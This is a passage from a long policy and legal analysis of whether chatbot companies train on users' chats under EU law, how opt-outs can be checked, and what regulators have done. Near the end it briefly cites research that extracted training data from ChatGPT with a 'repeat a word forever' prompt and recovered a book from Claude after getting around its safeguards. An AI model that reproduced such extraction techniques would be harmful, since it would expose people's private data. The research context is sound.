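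The article would provide some certainty, because no authority could insist that training on personal data always requires consent. This would particularly help small developers, who can't easily afford a long legal dispute. But the EDPB already accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. Companies and campaigners disagree mostly about whether training needs so many people's data and whether the benefits outweigh the intrusion, and the article leaves both questions to be decided case by case. ztfr.eu concluded that the Commission's version "clarifies, but it does not transform", and the same is true of the Council's.

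Salla's argument also has a weakness when applied to chats, because a right to train on one's own users' conversations is worth most to the companies with the most users, and these are largely American. noyb makes the same point about data in general. A European company such as Mistral would benefit too, but it would not get OpenAI's chats.

The Council's version changes the bargain that Barczentewicz described by restoring the legal basis for developers but not the unconditional right to object. Someone who supported the Commission's proposal because it benefited both sides could therefore reasonably oppose the Council's.

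### What the article would mean for a paying subscriber

If the EU adopts Article 88bis as the Council approved it, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who has left the training setting on would lose the argument that OpenAI always needs consent to train on private chats. The argument that OpenAI could ask first would also become weaker, because OpenAI would reply that lawmakers knew companies could ask and still allowed them to rely on legitimate interests.

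The more specific arguments would still apply. OpenAI would still have to show that it needs the subscriber's conversations and could not do as well with a sample or with masked text. A sales page that led the subscriber to expect privacy would still count in the balancing test. The article does not distinguish between free and paying users, so it would not change how much payment matters.

Training on health chats depends on the sensitive-data exception, which in the May draft did not cover data collected through prompts, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports. Everything a subscriber types into ChatGPT is a prompt. If the final law contains this exclusion, OpenAI will still need explicit consent or another existing exception to train on the chat about the chronic illness.

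Cornelißen does not mention the exclusion when summarising the October text, but the exception would be narrow even without it. It covers only sensitive data that is incidentally left in the training data, and the company must delete any it finds. OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about health, so it could hardly train on those conversations and claim that the diagnoses in them were left in incidentally.

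Without the exclusion for prompts, the exception would help a company that filters carefully but misses a message about epilepsy. On a literal reading of *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that one message could rule out the whole batch. Under the exception, the company could keep the batch, delete the message when it found it, and prevent the model from repeating it if deletion was no longer possible. That seems sensible, and it is probably the best reason for applying the exception to chats at all. With the exclusion, one missed message could still rule out the whole batch, as it could today.

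The proposed article would change little for the subscriber's mother, whose dementia is mentioned in another chat. She could object under Article 21, but only if she learned that the chat existed.

The subscriber would have gained most from the unconditional right to object in the Commission's proposal. Unlike OpenAI's opt-out, that right would arguably have covered stored and rated chats, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it or reserved it for subscribers. Under the Council's text, people who can't give grounds relating to their particular situation would still depend on the settings companies choose to offer. Parliament could restore the unconditional right when it adopts its position.

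## Whether anyone can check that chats were left out of training

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber can check OpenAI's promise of an ad-free service by looking at the screen, and users would post screenshots if ads appeared. A subscriber who turns training off can see that the setting is off, but not whether OpenAI copies their chats into a training set. They have to trust that the company's systems exclude those chats.

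Opt-outs also have exceptions, so finding an opted-out user's chat in a training set would not always prove that the company broke its promise. Anyone checking would need to know what the promise covers.

### What a training opt-out leaves open

Users can easily trigger the feedback exception by accident. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it after unlinking it from the user's ID.

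If Gemini's main privacy setting, Keep Activity, is off, Google does not use future chats to improve its models, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes an exception for feedback. A user who sends feedback also sends the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Someone who sends feedback about a recipe in the evening may therefore also send Google that morning's questions about an illness.

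Anthropic and Mistral also make an exception for chats that their safety systems flag. Anthropic may use these chats only for safety work, but Mistral's April 2026 terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Default Model Training Opt-Out*, let it use flagged or reported chats to improve its products. OpenAI's European policy mentions no such exception for training, though OpenAI does monitor chats for misuse. A subscriber who asks how many painkillers are dangerous may never learn whether software flagged the question.

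Unlike OpenAI's opt-out, Anthropic's also covers older chats. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company leaves them out of future training runs but does not remove them from runs that have already started.

| Company | Chats the user rates | Chats flagged for safety | Chats from before the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on the whole conversation | No separate training exception in the European policy | Opt-out does not apply |
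| Anthropic | May train on the whole conversation | May train its safety models on them | Excluded from future runs only |
| Google | May use the last 24 hours of chats | People may review them for safety | Keeps reviewed chats for up to three years |
| Mistral | May use the exchange if the user also comments | May use them to improve its products | Promises to stop using them |

Gemini's settings do not stop Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services, so the user also depends on how well Google anonymises. OpenAI has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which Codex, its coding agent, works, and turning off training in ChatGPT does not change that setting.

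The company can also change its terms later, as Anthropic did in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose a training setting by 8 October to keep using Claude. Outsiders can check such changes fairly well. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the switch for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas stores dated copies of terms with a digital fingerprint, so a company could not credibly deny what it had promised, but these archives can't show whether it kept the promise.

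### The preservation order of 2025

A court can also require a company to keep chats that users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain answers that reproduced the newspaper's articles.

The order affected Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and many business customers of OpenAI's API, but not Enterprise or Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). For more than four months, when a Plus subscriber deleted a chat, it disappeared from the account, but OpenAI kept a copy beyond the usual 30 days.

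The order did not permit training on those copies. OpenAI said it stored them separately, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that users' training settings still applied. Outsiders had no way to confirm these claims.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were. The list includes a few Spanish and British sites, but an ordinary subscriber's account would not be linked to a listed domain.

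An American court order is not a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, which recognises only obligations in EU law or the law of a member state. For its European users, OpenAI would have needed another legal basis, most likely its legitimate interest in obeying the court.

### Asking the company

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a company whether and why it uses their personal data, and request a copy of that data. CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in its guidance on AI that this copy includes extracts from training sets when people need them to exercise their other rights. It also recommends including any labels that annotators attached to the data.

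By the reasoning in *Pankki S* (2023), a subscriber could also ask OpenAI when and why it copied a chat into a training set. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank was entitled to know when and why employees had looked at his customer data, though generally not their names.

A subscriber who makes an access request has to rely on the company's answer. If the company has unlinked the training copies of chats from accounts, it can truthfully reply that it holds no training data linked to the subscriber, even though a copy of the chat is in the training set. As with an erasure request, the subscriber may then have to supply the chat's text so the company can search for it.

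Anthropic warns that it has limited ability to find a particular person in its training data because it does not link the data to individuals. That warning mainly concerns material from public websites. Anthropic knew which account each chat came from before it unlinked the copy, so it could have recorded in the account at that point that it had selected the chat for training. The record would not need to identify which copy was the subscriber's. OpenAI already keeps a record of each deletion request to verify that it complied.

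Requests about the finished model are harder to answer. CNIL recommends that developers query the model with carefully chosen prompts to see whether it has memorised the requester's data, and the requester may have to suggest the prompts. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, CNIL wants it to say so. If the developer still has the training data, it should confirm that it used the requester's data for training and that the model may have retained them.

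### What the newspapers' lawsuit has revealed

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more than an access request does. In July 2026 the New York Times and other publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and chat logs (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that OpenAI allegedly concealed its search tools for two years.

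The accusation rests partly on testimony that an OpenAI privacy engineer gave in April. According to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), the engineer allegedly disclosed that OpenAI had already searched its training data for copyrighted journalism. OpenAI had also allegedly assembled about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit began. In a heading of its *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), The New York Times accuses OpenAI of making billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

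*La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites user protection. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with a court order concerning 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request for sanctions.

If the publishers are right, a subscriber has reason to question a company's reply that it can't search its training data. A newspaper article is easier to search for than a chat, though, because the article's wording is public and fixed, while software may have masked or rewritten parts of the chat. Checking can also intrude on other people's privacy, since the publishers in the lawsuit sought millions of users' conversations as evidence.

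### Company records and private audits

The GDPR requires a company to keep records of its processing and, under Article 35, to assess the impact of high-risk uses in advance. A data protection authority can demand these documents, but a subscriber generally can't, and companies rarely publish them in full.

An impact assessment describes what the company planned, which might include using software to remove the chats of opted-out users before each training run, but it cannot show that the software worked. The logs of the system that prepares training data would be better evidence, because they can record which files the system used and which accounts it skipped.

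Private auditors sometimes see such logs. Many technology companies commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls over security, confidentiality and sometimes privacy. In the more thorough version, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over several months. The auditor could pick 50 opted-out accounts and check that their chats were not exported for training, but only if the company had included that control in the audit.

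Companies usually show these reports only to business customers under a confidentiality agreement. Most of those customers are on plans with training off by default, so the people who most need the evidence don't get it. In January 2025, Anthropic also announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That certificate covers whether a company has suitable policies and procedures and follows them, not whether a particular chat was left out of training.

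### The AI Act's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

In the user data section of the European Commission's template, the provider must state whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with its AI models, and whether it used data from its other services. If it did, it must describe those services in general terms.

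A subscriber learns little from a "yes", because OpenAI already discloses in its privacy policy that it trains on chats. The template doesn't require the provider to state how many chats it used, which plans they came from, or how it excluded users who had opted out. A "no" would be more informative, since it would cover everyone's chats.

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can investigate whether a summary is accurate. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Office's powers grew in summer 2026. It can now inspect AI systems that are part of designated large platforms or search engines, and systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. ChatGPT appears to fit both descriptions. But the Office enforces the AI Act, so it has no general duty to check whether a company respected an opt-out under the GDPR.

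### Audits under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties.

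One of these is an independent audit at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. The auditors can demand access to relevant data and premises, and OpenAI must publish their report, though it may remove confidential information. The first report will probably not appear before late 2027.

The audit covers compliance with the Digital Services Act, which contains no rule on AI training, but it could still address the subject indirectly. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks to fundamental rights, including the protection of personal data, and to consider how its own data practices affect those risks. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI considered the risk that opted-out chats enter training, and how it responded. The auditor could also decide that other risks, such as disinformation or harm to children, matter more.

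Article 40 also lets researchers approved by a national authority request data from a designated service to study systemic risks. A university team might ask how many chats from opted-out accounts OpenAI had found in its training sets, without asking for the chats themselves. OpenAI could seek to change the request if answering it would expose trade secrets. None of this helps users of Claude or Vibe unless the Commission designates those services too.

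### Inspection by a data protection authority

Data protection authorities have the strongest legal powers to check whether a company has honored an opt-out. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can audit the company, order it to provide information, and obtain access to personal data, equipment and premises. Their staff must keep business secrets confidential, which weakens a company's main reason for refusing to show its training data.

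An inspector could draw a random sample of chats that users wrote after opting out, leave out those covered by an exception, and search the training sets for copies. If the search found none of 3,000 sampled chats, the inspector could say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such chats had entered the training sets. If there were 100 million such chats, up to 100,000 could still be in the training sets.

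The search could also miss a chat if the company had masked names or paraphrased the text. The inspector could test for this first by searching for chats that the company admits using. A more serious problem is that the company supplies the training sets, so the inspector must be sure that none are missing.

A subscriber can ask a data protection authority to investigate by filing a complaint, but cannot choose how it investigates. Searching a large AI company's training sets takes specialised staff and computing power, and authorities have many other cases. An authority is more likely to run a targeted check if an employee or a technical test gives it reason to suspect the company.

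### Membership inference

Researchers have tried to use a method called membership inference to guess from a language model itself whether a particular text was in its training set. The method relies on the fact that a model tends to give a slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not trained on.

In a simple version, the tester measures the average probability the model gives each token of a chat and classifies the chat as "seen" if the average exceeds a threshold. This makes many mistakes, because any competent model gives a high probability to common phrases like "thank you for your help", even if the chat wasn't in its training data. Stronger versions compare the model with reference models that the tester has trained, some with the text and some without it.

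Membership inference tests try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a subscriber's chat. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in 2024 that these tests cannot prove it was (*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*). To convince a court, a subscriber would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when the company did not use the chat. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the chat. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, and they don't know what else was in its training set.

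Comparing the suspected chats with chats the model can't have seen, such as those written after its release, doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the two groups also differ in other ways. A model may predict a 2025 chat better than a 2026 chat because it was trained on other 2025 texts about the same drugs and news events. A difference caused by the chats' dates could then be mistaken for evidence that the model was trained on them.

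The test is also weak in practice, even for researchers who control the whole experiment. In a 2025 study, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues trained many reference models of up to one billion weights. They measured how often the attack gave a text from the training set a higher score than a text from outside it. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and in realistic conditions the attack stayed below 70%. This shows that models leak some information about their training data, but the attack is too unreliable to settle a dispute about one chat.

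Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage is much better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues accept it as a sound form of proof. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. With GPT-4.1 they got only about 4% of the book before the model refused to continue. A model is far less likely to repeat a chat, because most chats exist only once, while popular books appear on the web many times, in whole or in quotation.

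A subscriber who tries this should use a different account, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier chats through its memory feature and might repeat a passage that no model was trained on. CNIL similarly warns against confusing a model with the system around it, which may search the web or a database.

### A canary test

Zhang and colleagues also accept tests with canaries, which are random strings that someone plants in data. A trace of a canary in a model would show that the data were used for training. Canaries solve the main problem of membership inference because the tester knows exactly how they were chosen.

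Suppose a consumer association wants to test an opt-out. It takes the sentence "My uncle named his boat the ___ ___ ___" and prepares ten colours, ten animals and ten trades to fill the gaps. This makes 1,000 possible sentences, such as "the violet heron plumber". The test then has four steps:

1. The association draws one sentence at random and deposits a sealed record of it with a notary.
2. It types that sentence into chats on accounts with training switched off. It never rates an answer, and it uses none of the 1,000 sentences anywhere else.
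3. After the company releases a new model, someone measures the probability that the model gives to each of the 1,000 sentences and ranks them.
4. The notary opens the record, and the association looks up the rank of the planted sentence.

If the company did not train on the chats, the model contains no information about which sentence was drawn. Some sentences may still rank higher than others, perhaps because "grey" and "fox" are common words, but each was equally likely to be drawn. The planted sentence therefore has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, assuming no ties. Its chance of reaching rank r or better is r/1,000, so it would place third or better by chance 0.3% of the time.

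The association has to report every test it runs. If 50 groups each plant one canary with a company that honours its opt-outs, the chance that at least one canary ranks first is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A newspaper that heard only about that canary would wrongly conclude that the company had trained on opted-out chats. Planting several canaries gives stronger evidence, because with 20 independent canaries, two or more would rank first by chance only about once in 5,000 tries.

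A positive result would show that information about the canary reached the model, but not how. A browser extension might have leaked the chat, or the company might have trained on it because its safety system flagged it, which some companies' terms allow. Flagging is unlikely if the canary is a harmless sentence about a boat.

A negative result proves much less, because a company could train on opted-out chats without leaving a detectable trace of the canary:

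- It may have selected other chats. If it trains on 1% of them, the association needs about 300 separate chats for a 95% chance that at least one is selected.
- Its filters may have removed the canary. OpenAI's public Privacy Filter masks passwords and account numbers, so a string of random characters would be a poor choice.
- The model may have seen the canary too few times to remember it.
- The company may have used the chat for a different model, or to train a safety classifier.

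The third problem is probably the most serious. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted artificial sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times. They could detect longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, but still with many errors. A canary might work better in a company's model, because larger models memorise more and the company may train on a small set of chats several times in post-training. But companies also remove duplicates, which defeats repetition, the simplest way to make a model memorise a canary.

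Suppose that a canary the company trained on has only a 5% chance of ranking first, and that an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on the chats. If the canary ranks first, that probability rises to 98%, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 49%.

The association could make a negative result more informative by also planting different canaries on accounts with training switched on. If the test found those but not the ones from opted-out accounts, the association would have some evidence that the opt-out works. If the test found neither, the association would know that the test was too weak.

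Subscribers can't calculate the ranking themselves, because it requires the probability of every token in all 1,000 sentences and they see only the chatbot's answers. Some companies' APIs provide the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but these may not include the ones in the canary. The association could ask the model to complete the sentence thousands of times and count how often each answer appears, but this method would miss weak memorization. The company could easily calculate the ranking, and a data protection authority could order it to do so.

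### Ways for a company to prove exclusion

Outsiders can rarely prove that a company left a chat out of training, so researchers have looked for ways the company itself could prove it. None of the four companies in the table appears to offer consumers such proof.

**Signed data logs** are the cheapest option. Before each training run, the company would calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the ID of every chat it is about to use, and sort these fingerprints into a list. It would then combine them into a single fingerprint, sign it and publish it. If the company later changed the list, the published fingerprint would no longer match. A subscriber could ask for proof that a chat is absent, and the company would show the two neighbouring entries that the chat's fingerprint would fall between. Even for a billion chats, the proof would be only about two kilobytes.

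Web browsers have relied on similar public logs for years to detect fraudulent website certificates, so the technology is mature. The fingerprints should be made from chat IDs rather than the text, because masking a name in the text would change its fingerprint. The company would have to store the fingerprints apart from the de-identified chats, or they would link those chats back to the accounts. The main weakness is that the company chooses what to list, so the log cannot prove that the list is complete. It would still help an inspector or a whistleblower, because the company could not change the list undetected after a complaint.

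A **proof of training data** is meant to show that a company trained its finished model on the data it listed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method. The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data it used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next.

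Repeating 5% of the segments takes roughly 5% of the original computation, which is a lot for a large model. If a company had hidden chats in a single segment, this check would catch it only 5% of the time. The verifier needs similar hardware and access to the training data, including other users' chats. A company could also train one model on the chats, have it write synthetic text, and train a second model on that text. The second model's training records would contain no chats, so the verifier would also have to examine the first model.

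A company can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented a system that does this for AI training, Kaizen, in 2024. A verifier could check its proof in a fraction of a second, but producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one step for a language model with eight billion weights would take more than eight days, and training takes thousands of steps.

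**Secure hardware** is closer to practical use. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it. A company could publish a training program that rejects every chat from an opted-out account, and the processor could certify that this program produced the model. Apple has used a related approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which answers AI requests but does not train models. Outside researchers can inspect the software its servers run.

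Training is harder to protect because many processors must constantly exchange data. In 2025, Lee and colleagues found that training on four Nvidia processors took about eight times as long on average with protection switched on. Newer chips encrypt these exchanges in hardware, which should reduce the delay considerably.

The company would also own the machines meant to verify its claims. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and forge their signed statements. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and an AI company with its own data centre has it. A subscriber would therefore still need someone independent to inspect the data centre, or a cloud provider with no interest in helping the AI company cheat.

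## What regulators and courts can order, before and after training

A subscriber who can't prove that a company trained on a particular chat may still have a legal remedy. The GDPR requires the company to show that its training is lawful. An authority can stop the training, demand changes or, in an extreme case, order the company to delete the model.

### Who can act

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for OpenAI, and Google and Anthropic also serve European consumers through Irish companies. CNIL is the lead authority for Mistral. A lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the authorities cannot agree on it, the EDPB makes a binding decision.

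Other authorities can handle cases that affect people only in their own country. In an emergency, they can also use Article 66 to impose measures within their own territory for up to three months.

The Irish authority has a heavy workload. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and a staff of 295 at the end of the year. The authority issued four final decisions in large inquiries that year and has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018.

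A subscriber can also sue in their own country under Article 79, without waiting for an authority. Under Directive 2020/1828, approved consumer organisations can seek an injunction or compensation for many people at once. The Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022) that national law may let an association sue over GDPR breaches without a mandate from anyone affected. The German association that asked a Cologne court to stop Meta's AI training therefore did not need a user as claimant.

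### Orders, fines and damages

Article 58(2) gives authorities their corrective powers. For training on chats, the most useful are orders to:

- comply with a person's objection or request for erasure;
- change the training in a specified way by a specified date;
- limit or stop the use of the data, temporarily or permanently;
- erase the data.

Authorities can combine these orders with a fine. The Court of Justice ruled in *Újpest* (2024) that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it, so one investigation of a company could help subscribers who never learned about the training.

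Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of purpose limitation, data minimisation, the rules on legal basis or people's rights. The maximums are half that for breaches of other duties, such as data protection by design. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority may impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine over targeted advertising. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely upheld the findings against Amazon but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

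Article 82 entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm. Under *Österreichische Post* (2023), a breach of the GDPR alone is not enough, but the harm needn't be serious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that losing control of one's data can itself be harm, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate in a case about scraped Facebook profiles. At that rate, a group action for 100,000 subscribers would be worth €10 million. A court could well award less, or nothing, for training on chats, because strangers had published the Facebook data online, while a chat in a training set may never have left the company and its contractors.

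### Who has to prove what

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that the controller bears the burden of proving that it collected the data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and processed them lawfully.

This makes some breaches fairly easy to establish. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), accused OpenAI of failing to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before training started. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of the impact assessment it gave the Garante was dated 24 February 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). An authority can compare such dates without searching a training set.

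The burden of proof helps a subscriber less when the company denies having used the chat at all. If the subscriber left the training setting on, OpenAI's policy shows that the chat was eligible for training. If the subscriber opted out, a company that kept no logs of the accounts it excluded would have trouble demonstrating compliance, even if nobody found the chat in its training set.

In a claim for damages, the subscriber must still prove that they suffered harm and that the breach caused it. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

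### Italy's order and the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of Plus subscribers. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. One required OpenAI to rely on consent or legitimate interests, instead of contract, as its legal basis for training on users' data. If it chose legitimate interests, it had to give users an easily accessible way to object to training on their chats. OpenAI chose legitimate interests and reported on 28 April that it had published an opt-out form. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the Garante let ChatGPT return.

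In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It alleged that OpenAI had not proved it had a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and had not properly carried out an earlier information campaign.

The Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as OpenAI's EU base by the time the Garante imposed the fine. The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that ended before the recognition in February 2024. The court found no legal basis for that distinction and said it would force judges to examine the merits just to decide which authority was competent.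 It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. There appears to be no public report of an appeal.

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises the ruling because it may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI's conduct at launch. The Irish authority's competence depends on OpenAI's Dublin company, which came after that conduct. They warn that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation in about a dozen European countries, could escape in the same way by opening an EU office shortly before a fine. The objection is serious, and they suggest the Court of Justice may have to settle it. The dispute matters little for chats that subscribers write now, because the Irish authority is competent for those whether or not the ruling is right.

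The ruling also did not change the 2023 conditions, and OpenAI had already met the one on objecting to training. The Garante's order changed the product within a month, but three more years of proceedings produced no fine. In 2025, Italy fined another chatbot company, Luka, €5 million over its companion app Replika, partly because Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data.

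### X and Meta

In 2024 the social network X used its European users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. That August, Ireland's data protection authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop this. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used this power against an AI system.

X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made that commitment permanent in September. This probably explains why heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations* says X agreed to the suspension "at least temporarily", while the law firm news service Out-Law calls it permanent. Out-Law also reports that X deleted the data it had used, but there is no report that X deleted or retrained any models already trained on that data.

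The commitment left open whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025), and it does not appear to have announced a decision. In February 2026 it opened a second Grok inquiry, which concerns sexualised images, not training (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

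The Irish authority intervened before Meta had started training, and in June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. During the pause, the authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. The pause led to clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details and filters on the model's answers. But when Meta went ahead in May 2025, people still had to object to keep their posts out of training.

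### Action on private messages and chats in 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission does most of its work on AI out of public view. It reports that between 2021 and 2025 it engaged with companies, including OpenAI, on about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence a product before launch. This process can prevent a problem at little expense, but subscribers can't easily see what a company promised or cite it in court.

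On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission made some of this work public in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). Several technology companies had planned to train on emails and direct messages that their AI agents could read after a user connected an account. The Commission calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. The companies, which it does not name, have committed not to do it. Some have also committed not to train on sensitive data, though talks on this continue.

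A ChatGPT subscriber could use this statement as an argument. A colleague's angry email is equally private whether an agent fetches it from an inbox or the subscriber pastes it into a chat, and the colleague doesn't know in either case. If training on the fetched copy is unlawful, OpenAI needs a good reason to train on the pasted one.

OpenAI could reply that an agent can read a whole mailbox, while a subscriber chooses what to paste into a chat. It could also note that the authority, in the same statement, reminds people of their right to opt out of training, which suggests that it does not object to every opt-out system. The statement does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations, and the closest decision on those is still the Belgian one of November 2026.

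| Case | Main issues | When the authority acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Legal basis, transparency, age checks | After launch | New legal basis and an opt-out within weeks |
| Italy's fine, 2024 | Proof of a legal basis, transparency, data breach, age checks | After launch | Annulled in 2026 |
| Ireland and X, 2024 | Lawfulness of using public posts | After training had begun | Use stopped, data deleted |
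| Ireland and Meta, 2024–2025 | Legal basis, transparency, objection | Before training | Pause of nearly a year, stronger safeguards |
| Belgium and a chatbot app, 2026 | Legal basis, explicit consent for sensitive chats | While the app was in use | Order to comply, open to appeal |
| Ireland and AI agents, 2026 | Private messages, people who never agreed, sensitive data | Before training | Companies dropped their plans |

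None of these cases was mainly about purpose limitation or data minimisation. An authority can check a legal basis or a privacy notice from documents, but to show that a company used too many chats, it needs evidence of how well the model would have worked with fewer. The Irish authority says its private supervision has improved data minimisation. Its 2026 report has a chapter on data minimisation but no separate chapter on purpose limitation.

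### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model trained on a subscriber's chats contains personal data, the subscriber's rights apply to the model as well as to the training set.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and learns how they relate, so its weights contain no record about a particular person. It added that extracting a memorised passage may require special attacks that take disproportionate effort. On this view, a subscriber has rights over the training data and the chatbot's answers but not over the weights, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

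By contrast, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set or that ordinary queries could produce such data. The company must document its assessment, which has to cover all the means of obtaining the data that it or someone else is reasonably likely to use. CNIL also considers some models anonymous, but thinks that large language models trained on public sources generally are not.

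Experiments make Hamburg's general claim hard to defend. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce other text. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, some with real people's contact details. Researchers later extracted a nearly complete Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the problem did not end with that early version of ChatGPT.

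Hamburg is right that a model can't store most of its training data. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates the capacity of models like GPT at about 3.6 bits per weight. If the estimate holds for models larger than those tested, one with eight billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. If that model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens, which leaves little room for a chat that appeared only once.

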